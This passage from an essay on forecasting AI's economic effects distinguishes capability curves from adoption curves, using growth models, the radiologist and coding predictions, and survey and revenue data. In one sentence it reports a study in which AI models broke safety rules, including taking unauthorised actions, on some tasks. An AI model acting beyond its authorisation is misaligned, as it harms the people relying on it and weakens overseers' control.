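or a TFP gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years. Acemoglu then lowers it to a little over half a percent, because the trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and AI will do less well on harder ones. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate as about 0.05 percent a year for productivity and 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade for GDP.

This calculation uses the 23 percent figure in place of an adoption curve. The figure comes from a study of which visual tasks would cost less to do with computer vision than with the people who do them now. Using it as the share of work that firms will automate in ten years assumes that they will automate everything worth automating within the decade and nothing else. That is quite an optimistic view of adoption. The estimate is low because so little of the work is worth automating, and that depends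 on the cost and reliability of AI, which have changed a great deal since the study. If 60 percent of exposed work were worth automating, the same arithmetic would give 1.8 percent.

### The Penn Wharton projection

In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon). The paper keeps Acemoglu's factors and multiplies them by an adoption rate that rises over time.

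Arnon's exposure figure is 40 percent, twice Acemoglu's, although both start from the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. One version of those ratings sorts tasks into five bands by how much of the task AI could do: none, less than half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all of it. For convenience, the raters also gave the bands scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu read the scores as percentages, so he took the middle band to be tasks of which AI could do only half, and left it out. Arnon used the band's definition and counted it at 70 percent. These different readings explain a large part of the two forecasts' disagreement about capability.

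Arnon also takes 23 percent as the share worth automating, so AI could affect just under 10 percent of GDP at first and about 15 percent after two decades. Labour savings on that work start at 25 percent and rise to 40 percent. Arnon bases the adoption rate on the personal computer, the internet, the smartphone and cloud computing, counting from the IBM PC in 1981, the Netscape browser in 1995, the iPhone in 2007 and Amazon's storage service in 2006. After a decade, 40 to 50 percent of workers used each technology at work. Arnon combines the four curves into one and extends it to 35 years. The paper projects a TFP gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. AI's contribution to growth peaks in 2032 at about 0.2 percentage points.

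Arnon's forecast improves on the other two by separating "worth automating" from "adopted so far". In the model of Korinek and colleagues, a low d could mean either that AI isn't profitable for most instances or that firms haven't started using it yet, and these would call for different forecasts. The weakness of Arnon's forecast is that it needs the share of profitable work that people do with AI, while the historical curves measure reach and don't show how long that share takes to grow.

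| | Acemoglu | Arnon | Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can affect | 20% | 40% | 30% in 2030 |
| Share of it worth automating | 23% | 23%, rising | Part of d |
| Adoption | Complete within ten years | Curve based on four earlier technologies | d, a logistic curve at 40% in 2030 |
| Saving in labour costs per use | 27% | 25%, rising to 40% | 36% in 2030 |
| TFP gain | 0.7% over ten years | 1.5% by 2035 | 3.1% by 2030 |

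### Weak links

Multiplying fractions works well for small changes. It treats a saving on one task as worth the same whatever happens to the others, and this fails once AI does some tasks extremely well and others not at all. A company that can review a contract in a second still can't sign it until someone has negotiated the price. Economists call the slow tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much they limit growth. (Charles Jones is also one of the writers of the Anthropic Institute paper.)

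The strength of the limit depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks need each other. Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP while the output of all other tasks stays the same. GDP then rises by the factor

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

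Software is about 2 percent of GDP. Unlimited free software would add about 2 percent to GDP with σ at 0.5, and less than 1 percent with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer. If machines did a third of the economy's work, roughly all the cognitive labour, at infinite speed, GDP would rise by just under a fifth with σ at 0.3, rise by half at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75.

The gain of just under a fifth is a short-run figure, because the calculation leaves everyone else's output unchanged. The people and equipment that used to do the automated third would presumably move to the remaining work. If they moved without any loss of productivity, GDP would go up by a further factor of 1 / (1 − s), or 1.5, and the total gain would be nearly 80 percent, about four times the short-run figure. Accountants don't become nurses without some loss of productivity, so the actual gain should lie between the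 two figures for a long time.

The case for a low σ rests partly on the history of computers. Chips today have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share of income that goes to computers in American business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have shifted spending towards it as it got cheaper. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour also mostly find values below 1. All this evidence comes from machines that did a limited set of tasks, so it may not apply to a technology that can take on new kinds of task.

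Weak links limit the gains from full adoption. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks. If everyone used it on every instance of those tasks and it worked infinitely fast, the simple formula would give an infinite gain. With the σ of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, TFP would rise by at most about 49 percent unless m increased.

The model treats a shortfall in adoption as the same kind of bottleneck as a task AI can't do. It assumes that contracts reviewed with AI can replace contracts reviewed by hand no more easily than contract review can replace plumbing. That seems wrong for many tasks. If a law firm is slow to use AI for contract review, its clients can take their contracts to a faster rival, but no firm can hand its negotiations to an AI that can't negotiate. Competition can therefore remove a bottleneck caused by slow adoption, but not one that will remain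 until AI improves.

Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron build the limit into each occupation. Verschuere and Cameron estimate how much of a job AI can complete from end to end, and reason that if a fifth of the job must stay human, the whole can go at most five times faster. Their limits are 12 percent for construction, about 68 percent for information, technology and finance, and 75 percent for customer service. They then model separately how fast AI becomes able to do tasks, how fast firms hand out the tools, how fast people redesign their work and how fast AI replaces workers. These distinctions are useful, but they also hold that the limits don't rise as models improve, because physical, regulated and personal work is out of software's reach. A fixed ceiling of that kind is a strong assumption for a technology that is still improving quickly. (Both work for a trading firm whose own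 account may hold shares in AI companies.)

### How soon the links give way

Over a longer period, growth depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate two cases. If AI continues the automation of the past seventy years, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, and it becomes explosive around 2060 provided machines can eventually do every task. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

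*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes these bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of the framework but puts growth in 2040 at 30 percent or more, against 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, mainly because he expects automation to come earlier. This disagreement is about the capability curve, and a forecaster can track it by watching which tasks AI still fails at.

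Adoption has almost no part in Jones and Tonetti's model. A firm hands a task to machines as soon as that costs less than paying people, with no delay for trials, training or old equipment. The slow growth in the model comes from capability and weak links alone, and an adoption lag like the one that held back electric motors would slow it further.

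## Forecasting errors that come from confusing the two

Forecasters who multiply capability by adoption have to state their assumptions about both. Most public forecasts instead start from a test result, a user count or the history of electricity, and draw a conclusion about jobs or growth that also depends on a second, unstated quantity. This leads to five main mistakes. Forecasters infer economic impact from a capability curve, demand for workers from a measure of use, or the end of AI's progress from a dip in adoption. They also mistake a large number of users for heavy use, and assume that AI must follow the average lag of past technologies.

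### Hinton's advice on radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, according to a longer version of the quote in Inside Story. He was extrapolating the capability curve of image-recognition software, which was improving quickly.

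That part of the forecast was fairly accurate. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. By February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026).

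But Hinton was giving career advice, which requires a forecast of how many radiologists hospitals will want. A radiology residency often lasts five or six years after medical school, so a student who started medical school in 2016 would finish training around 2026. The advice was sound only if hospitals would want far fewer radiologists from then on. Instead, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, and in May 2026, 1,470 radiology job postings had been open for more than 60 days.

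Roughly half of US radiologists use AI in some capacity, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients*. But according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's essay, models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they move to a different hospital, and radiologists spend only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spend most of the rest talking to patients, teaching and doing administrative work. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public health insurers, also pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read.

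Meanwhile radiologists' caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made imaging cheaper and faster. Suppose that AI doubles the reading speed of half of all radiologists, and that the rest of their work grows in line with the number of scans. The number of radiologists that hospitals need then changes by a factor of

1.25 × (1 − 0.36 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.14

so they need 14 percent more. If AI did all the reading everywhere, the factor would be 1.25 × 0.64, or 0.8, and hospitals would need a fifth fewer. They would still have to train new radiologists to replace those who retire.

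The economist Joshua Gans found Hinton's talk compelling when he heard it. But as Gans recalls in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the book he then co-wrote, *Prediction Machines*, listed five roles that people would keep in medical imaging, such as choosing which image to take and overriding the machine. The book held up better because its forecast was based on the work itself and which parts of it a good image reader would leave undone. It didn't claim that radiologists would necessarily fill those roles.

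Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong on timing but not on direction (reprinted in The Star as *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, 2025). He may yet be right about the direction. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. Hospital leaders who share this view are also making a claim about capability, but they name regulation as the obstacle to adoption.

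### Ninety percent of the code

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Many people took this to mean that companies would soon need 90 percent fewer programmers. But the share of code that AI writes measures use, and writing code is one of several tasks in a programmer's job.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on his prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code in a February 2026 interview, published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and for many people using its models, but called it "a very weak criterion". He said writing 90 percent of the code and needing 90 percent fewer engineers were "worlds apart", and described the steps between them. AI writes 90 percent of the lines, then all of them.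 It then does 90 percent of engineers' complete tasks, including testing features and writing memos, and eventually everything engineers do today. Even then, engineers could move to higher-level work. Demand for them falls by 90 percent only at the end of this sequence, which Amodei does expect to happen.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the steps are. The Productivity Institute's figures on software teams imply that writing code takes about 35 percent of the time needed to release a piece of software. If AI wrote 90 percent of the lines instantly, it would save

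0.35 × 0.9 ≈ 0.32

or 32 percent of engineers' time. A company that wanted no more software than before could then manage with about a third fewer engineers, and a company that wanted 46 percent more software would need all of them.

By the same arithmetic, raising AI's share of the lines of code from 90 to 100 percent saves only another 3.5 percent of the time. Amodei thinks this step makes a big difference to productivity. He could be right if full automation means engineers no longer have to look at the code, because checking and testing take up much of the other 65 percent.

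Patel made the point with compilers, an older technology that turns a programmer's text into machine instructions. Compilers already write all the lines that a computer runs, but nobody would measure their effect on productivity by counting those lines.

The audience made the mistake here, but Amodei gave it some encouragement by also warning that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amodei has more recently argued that AI may change some kinds of work and create more of it. His forecast about code could come true within a year without providing much evidence for his forecast about jobs.

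### Apollo's chart

In September 2025 Torsten Slok of Apollo published *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, a short note charting Census Bureau data. The share of firms with more than 250 employees that used AI had fallen from nearly 14 percent in June to about 12 percent in August. Slok concluded only that the data were starting to show a slowdown in adoption among large companies.

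Others went much further. Wilkins, in *Data Shows That AI Use Is Now Declining at Large Companies*, saw signs of "a major slowdown". Fortune (2025) called the dip a reversal after a steep climb from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 9.2 percent in the second quarter of 2025, but those figures appear to be the rates for firms of all sizes. ITPro, in *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*, asked whether AI had already peaked. It quoted Arpit Gupta, a finance professor at New York University, who suggested that "trillions in AI cap ex should probably be reconsidered."

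Gupta's conclusion holds only if large firms were cutting back on AI overall, not just on the production uses that the Bureau's old question covered, and if other firms were following the same trend. But in the same survey, the rate of AI use among all firms rose from 8.8 to 9.7 percent in two weeks, and 13.7 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, up from 9.2 percent at the end of 2024.

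Most importantly, demand for the computing power that the capital spending buys needn't fall when fewer firms use AI, because it also depends on how heavily users use AI, which the Bureau's question didn't cover. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's revenue rose from $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion during 2025, the year of the dip.

The Bureau broadened its question two months later, so nobody can tell whether the dip would have lasted on the old measure. When Willison redrew Apollo's chart, he found that the share of large firms using AI under the new wording rose by about ten points between February and October 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a peak the summer before. Apollo had extended its claim to firms of every size in a follow-up note, *AI Adoption Rates Starting to Flatten Out*, but the rate for all firms also rose during 2026, by about five points.

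Even a real dip in adoption would be poor evidence about AI's abilities. Firms can drop a tool because it fails, because their budget runs out, or because they're switching to a better one.

### Many users and heavy use

ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after its release, and people often cite this growth as a sign that AI will spread through the economy at a similar speed. According to ITPro, analysts at the bank UBS wrote in June 2025 that AI adoption would soon cross a 10 percent threshold that American online shopping had taken 24 years to reach.

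This forecast of the Census series was right, since the share of firms using AI reached about 10 percent by late 2025, but the comparison with online shopping uses two different kinds of measure. The AI figure counts every firm that uses AI at all, while the online shopping figure is almost certainly its share of retail sales, which passed 10 percent around 2019. A firm that did 1 percent of its production work with AI counted in full, while a shop that made 1 percent of its sales online added very little to the retail share.

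The closest equivalent for AI is the share of working hours in which people use it, which was 5.3 percent in August 2026. The median forecast from economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) is 10.1 percent in 2030. If that is right, AI will take seven or eight years from ChatGPT's release to reach the level that online shopping reached in 24 years. That is about three times as fast, while the UBS comparison makes AI look about eight times as fast.

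### The forty-five-year rule

Comin and Hobijn's average lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country is a poor guide to when chatbots arrive. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it would put the average arrival in 2067, but people in much of the world could open ChatGPT the week it came out. Many of the technologies behind the average needed wires, rails or factories in each country, whereas a chatbot needs only devices that people already own.

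Forecasters usually apply a looser version of the rule. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists who expected only modest growth from AI most often cited slow and uneven diffusion. They pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity measurably. Their forecasts are for 2030 and 2050, so nobody can score them yet.

The looser version is more reasonable, because the delay it describes came largely from reorganising work, and already having the devices does little to speed that up. But the length of the delay is hard to estimate. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives 40 years for electrification and 20 for computers. A forecaster could average them and expect AI to take 30 years, or continue the halving and expect 10, and two cases are too few to show which method is better.

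The limited evidence from AI points to shorter lags, at least in buying it. Amodei told Patel that large enterprises adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, many months later than start-ups because the tool has to pass legal, security and compliance checks. Even so, he said, they are moving much faster than they usually do with new technology. He is describing his own customers and a tool that is easy to set up, so his account is weak evidence of how long companies take to redesign their work.

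Extrapolating recent growth would be as mechanical as applying the 45-year rule. Amodei says Anthropic's revenue has grown roughly tenfold a year. Three more years at that rate would take it from $10 billion to $10 trillion, or about a third of US GDP, but he expects growth to slow.

### How much of the disagreement is confusion

Some disputes about AI's future disappear when forecasters separate the two curves. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to deploy those machines. If one news story quoted the first date and another quoted the second, they would seem to report a 69-year disagreement, even though both dates come from the same survey. Both dates are also uncertain. The median for full automation was 2164 in the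 previous survey, and small changes in wording can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

But the RAND researchers conclude that much disagreement remains even when people share definitions and information. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts of AI's effect on growth. Economists mostly forecast 0.1 to 1.5 percent a year, and AI insiders 3 to 30 percent. After ten years, the economists' range would make the economy 1 to 16 percent larger than it would otherwise be, while the insiders' range would make it from a third larger to nearly 14 times as large.

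Cunningham traced the gap mainly to how capable each group expects AI to become, and less to differences over how fast AI spreads or how easily its services can replace human ones. On this view, most economists with low forecasts doubt that AI will become highly capable, rather than expecting firms to be slow to adopt it. Acemoglu's estimate fits this view, since it is low mainly because so little work is worth automating.

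Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030, then forecast the economy under each level and overall.

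In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, and the researchers told respondents that the scenarios described capability, not adoption.

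On average, economists gave a 61 percent probability to moderate or rapid progress, with 47 percent for the moderate scenario and 14 percent for the rapid one. Yet the median economist forecast GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year for both 2025 to 2029 and 2045 to 2049, compared with 2.4 percent over the past five years.

The two answers look contradictory but aren't. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 in the moderate and 3.3 in the rapid. Weighted by the probabilities, they give

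0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

which matches the overall forecast. An economist who was certain of rapid progress would still expect only 3.3 percent, or 0.8 points more. Differences over capability can't do much to growth forecasts when each level of capability leads to roughly the same growth.

Karger and colleagues measured this by dividing the variance of the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into four parts.

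| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of capability | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of capability | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which level AI will reach | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which level AI will reach | 0.3% |

Most of the spread is uncertainty. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what a given level of capability would do to the economy.

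The survey's 0.3 percent is too low because the researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so an economist who expected slow progress and one who expected moderate progress counted as agreeing about capability. Economists differed a lot on how likely the slow scenario was, with the middle half giving it anywhere from 17 to 60 percent. But growth in the two scenarios differs by only 0.6 points, so by a rough calculation, separating them would add just one or two percentage points to the share.

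A more serious problem is that respondents could interpret the same scenario differently. Two respondents might both assume rapid progress, while one pictured AI just past the threshold and the other pictured AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement they attribute to economics may be about capability instead. They think the effect is small, because respondents' written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, with faster progress on cognitive work and slower progress on robots.

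The rapid scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, before much of that AI exists. The forecast for 2045 to 2049 is more informative because it allows 15 years for adoption. For that period, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario, with AI assisting 62 percent of working hours. Slow adoption can't be the main limit on growth in that forecast, so the economists must also be assuming modest gains per use, bottlenecks elsewhere, or other drags on growth such as ageing and people leaving the workforce.

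The survey and Cunningham's comparison also cover different people. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey, and the AI experts among them were hardly more optimistic about capability than the economists, giving a 62 percent probability to moderate or rapid progress. Their median forecast for growth in the rapid scenario was 5.3 percent by the late 2040s, far below the 30 percent at the top of Cunningham's range. As Cunningham argues, the most extreme forecasts probably assume AI that goes well beyond the rapid scenario. Some also assume that AI will drive scientific breakthroughs, which respondents who expected the most growth tended to emphasise, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey.

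Confusing the two curves explains little of the disagreement among the economists in this survey, since the questions separated capability from adoption and the answers still differed widely. It explains more of the public argument, where someone can cite a statistic about who uses AI in response to a claim about what it can do.

### Reading a forecast

Three checks catch most of these errors.

1. **Find the curve that the forecast extrapolates.** Test scores, time horizons and prices for a given ability are capability measures. Numbers of users, working hours and vendors' revenue are adoption measures. The date and the exact question matter as well. AI Frontiers judged in May 2026 that the sceptics were ahead, partly because Census data put AI use below 10 percent in most sectors. By then the Bureau's broader question was giving 17 to 20 percent for the economy as a whole.

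2. **Work out what it assumes about the other curve.** A forecast based on capability that doesn't mention adoption usually assumes that everyone uses AI wherever it works, and in the "substantial" scenario of Korinek and colleagues that assumption more than doubles the gain. A forecast based on adoption that doesn't mention capability usually assumes that AI stays as it is. Hinton's forecast was of the first kind, and Gupta's remark was of the second.

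3. **Turn it into a prediction for next year.** Hinton's advice implied that hospitals would soon start cutting the number of radiologists they trained. Anyone could have checked this every year. In 2025 American programmes in diagnostic radiology offered 1,208 residency positions, 4 percent more than the year before.

Comparing forecasts also requires putting them in the same units. AI Frontiers describes a "25-fold difference" between Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.71 percent productivity gain over ten years and one of Korinek's scenarios, in which GDP grows 18 percent in a single year. On a yearly basis, the ratio is about 250.

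The economists' forecasts of AI use at work illustrate the third check. The table starts from the 5.3 percent of working hours recorded in August 2026 and uses a constant percentage growth rate to reach each forecast for 2030.

| Economists' median forecast | Hours assisted by AI in 2030 | Implied figure for August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 8.0% | 5.9% |
| Overall forecast | 10.1% | 6.2% |
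| Moderate progress | 12.9% | 6.6% |
| Rapid progress | 24.2% | 7.7% |

The first three figures for 2027 are too close together to tell apart in a survey whose results fell by a full point between spring and August 2026. A reading of 8 percent or more would favour the rapid path, but it would be evidence only about adoption, since use could rise that much because AI had improved or because people had learned to use the AI they already had.

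## Whether slow adoption is a lag or a missing capability

In September 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. A month earlier, Americans were using generative AI for about 5% of their working hours, according to Harvard's tracker. The gap may be an adoption lag, in which firms need time to make use of what AI can already do. Or AI that can prove a famous theorem may still be unable to do most of the work that employers pay for. The explanations lead to different forecasts because a lag shrinks with time even if models stop improving, while a missing capability requires a better model.

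### Patel's argument

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks people use the lag as an excuse. He calls it "cope", slang for a comforting story people tell themselves.

1. Firms pay people an enormous amount for their work.
2. An AI that could do a person's job would be easier to take on than a person.
3. If such an AI existed, firms would therefore soon be spending trillions of dollars a year on it.
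4. They spend far less, so no such AI exists yet.

On the first step, Patel puts the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year. On the second, he says an AI could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up the skills of every other copy already at work there. Hiring people is also risky, because employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. A firm that had found a good AI could run more copies of it. Patel also quotes the writer Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants manage to join an economy immediately and says an AI with their abilities could do the same.

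Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell). An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that a person learns one lab's way of preparing slides, or the lab's next small task, from a few corrections, but that nobody would build a training pipeline for each.

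If the steps hold, the argument shows at most that AI can't yet replace a whole employee. Amodei said the same when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He said that if he had the "country of geniuses in a data center" that he expects, everyone in Washington would know it, and "we don't have that now." A firm can't hire an AI that does a fifth of an accountant's tasks the way it would hire an accountant. It has to split up the job and rearrange the rest, which takes time, so adoption can still lag behind the abilities that AI already has.

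### Whether an AI would be easy to take on

Much of what experienced employees know isn't in a company's records. *Why software automation is hard* treats this unwritten knowledge as an obstacle for coding agents. A commenter replied with a parody in which a company that has lost all but one of its engineers can never train replacements, because new hires weren't at the old meetings either. Companies do train replacements, so unwritten knowledge is an obstacle only for workers who can't pick it up.

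Patel has spent years trying to build AI tools for his podcast, and he rates the models seven out of ten at choosing the best clips from a transcript. He still hires people for this because an editor improves over months of feedback and the models don't. A small podcast needs no security review before it uses a chatbot, so his experience is fairly clean evidence of a missing capability, though it comes from one user in early 2026. Amodei replied that coding agents learn what they need by reading the existing code. Patel answered that few other jobs keep such a complete record.

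The claim about vetted copies is weaker. *AI's Reliability Gap* summarises a 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5 broke safety rules seriously enough to matter on 6 percent of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12 percent, for example by taking unauthorised actions. Newer models have replaced both, but copying a model still copies its faults, so a thousand copies tend to make the same mistake where a thousand employees would make different ones. The vetting also has to start again whenever the developer changes the model.

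The comparison with immigrants gives some support to both explanations. A programmer who moves to another country can start work within weeks, but a surgeon usually can't, however skilled, because the new country requires its own exams and often a repeat of several years' training. Even the programmer benefits from employment contracts, payroll systems and liability rules that have developed around human workers over centuries. AI has no equivalent yet, so a fully capable system would still face some delay.

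### What AI revenue shows

In December 2025, Patel wrote that AI companies' revenue was ten thousand times too low for AI to be as capable as knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. That exaggerated the gap. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $30 billion at the start of 2026. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, the gap was a thousandfold.

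The gap has narrowed a lot since. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives OpenAI's run rate as $50 billion in October, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's as $81 billion. Together they come to $131 billion, about a 230th of $30 trillion. Anthropic records the full amount customers pay through cloud providers, while OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's run rate would be about $70 billion, according to Mills, and the total would be about $151 billion.

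Revenue has grown 4.4-fold in ten months. At that rate, it would close the 230-fold gap and reach $30 trillion in about three years. Growth is unlikely to continue at that rate for so long, but the calculation shows that even a huge revenue shortfall is compatible with a lag of a few years.

Revenue also understates how much work AI does, because AI costs less than the people it replaces. If AI did work worth $1 trillion in wages and AI companies charged a tenth of that, they would earn $100 billion. Competition pushes prices down further. Trillions in revenue is therefore too strict a test of whether AI can do the work, and hours of work done would be a better one.

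### Amodei's two exponentials

Amodei replied that Patel had treated two fast curves as one. The first is the models' capability, and the second is the diffusion into the economy that follows from it. He expects diffusion to be much faster than for any earlier technology but "not infinitely fast."

Amodei's example was Claude Code, a programming tool that a developer can set up in minutes but that large companies adopt many months after start-ups do. He said large companies have to complete legal, security and compliance checks, and their executives have to decide that the tool is worth, say, $50 million, convince managers two levels down, and plan how to bring it to 3,000 developers. A company may also have an old program that checks code before release and doesn't work with the new tool. Amodei said the model can rewrite that program, but someone has to tell it to.

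This is useful evidence because the product is the same for both kinds of customer. If a start-up uses it in January and a food distributor in September, the eight months can't be due to the model's abilities. The lag also matters more when use grows quickly. If each customer's use grows tenfold a year from the day it starts, a customer six months behind uses

10^(−0.5) ≈ 0.32

or about a third as much as one that started on time.

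Amodei's company sells Claude Code and needs investors, so it benefits from the view that the product is ready and customers are slow to adopt it. But he also said, against that interest, that unreliable computer use (operating a machine through its screen, as a person does) was one of the things "actually blocking deployment." This is a missing capability, and it affects most office work. Scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in 15 months, but he thought models still had to become more reliable.

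Amodei and Patel disagree less than they seem to. Amodei guessed that his "country of geniuses" would arrive in one to two years, with trillions in revenue following one or two years later, or five at most. Patel accepted that diffusion would cause a slight slowdown.

### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much longer lag. They argued for this view in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, and have defended it since. Narayanan's slides on the essay, which share its title, divide progress into four stages, each with a different limit on its speed.

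| Stage | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods, such as language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products, such as a code editor with AI | Trials of whether users work faster | Reliability, and the last details of making a product work |
| Early adoption by individuals | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation of organisations and institutions | Economic statistics | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

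According to the slides, AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades." The essay argues that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so a better model doesn't remove them. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor mention American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. They also argue that AI often speeds up steps that earlier software had already made fast, and that in competitive fields such as law, each side uses the gains to keep up with the other. If both sides to a contract can review drafts in a minute, they may exchange more drafts.

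Nearly a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on a given day. This is clear evidence of a lag, since users could already select the better model. But the same example counts against the view that such lags must last decades. Use of the thinking models jumped in August 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. That product change removed an obstacle that had looked like people's slowness to change their habits.

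Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, apply the view to the field where AI is strongest. They describe software development as a sandwich of deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI shrinks the middle layer, but they write that the outer layers will resist "capability improvements alone." A better model could presumably help decide what to build, so their claim depends on whether the main obstacle is accountability for that decision and persuading the customer.

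Critics argue that a slow start does not imply a slow future. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is continuous with past technologies. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* points out that later inventions have tended to reach most American homes faster than electricity and the telephone did. A forecaster who uses history should therefore include this trend toward faster adoption.

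Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years, thinks the main question is whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement changes only the technical design, while the bottlenecks lie elsewhere. In a footnote to their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. Amodei told Patel he guessed that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20 percent overall in February 2026, up from 5 percent six months before. That is still far from AI improving itself without people.

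Narayanan and Kapoor have also narrowed their claim. They say it doesn't depend on capability reaching a limit, so neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind about it. This makes the view consistent but hard to test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, add that the argument about slow effects applies to firms and labour markets. Criminals can misuse AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. The same reasoning implies that legitimate users who need nobody's permission should also adopt AI quickly, which a forecaster can check.

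### Barriers that British firms name

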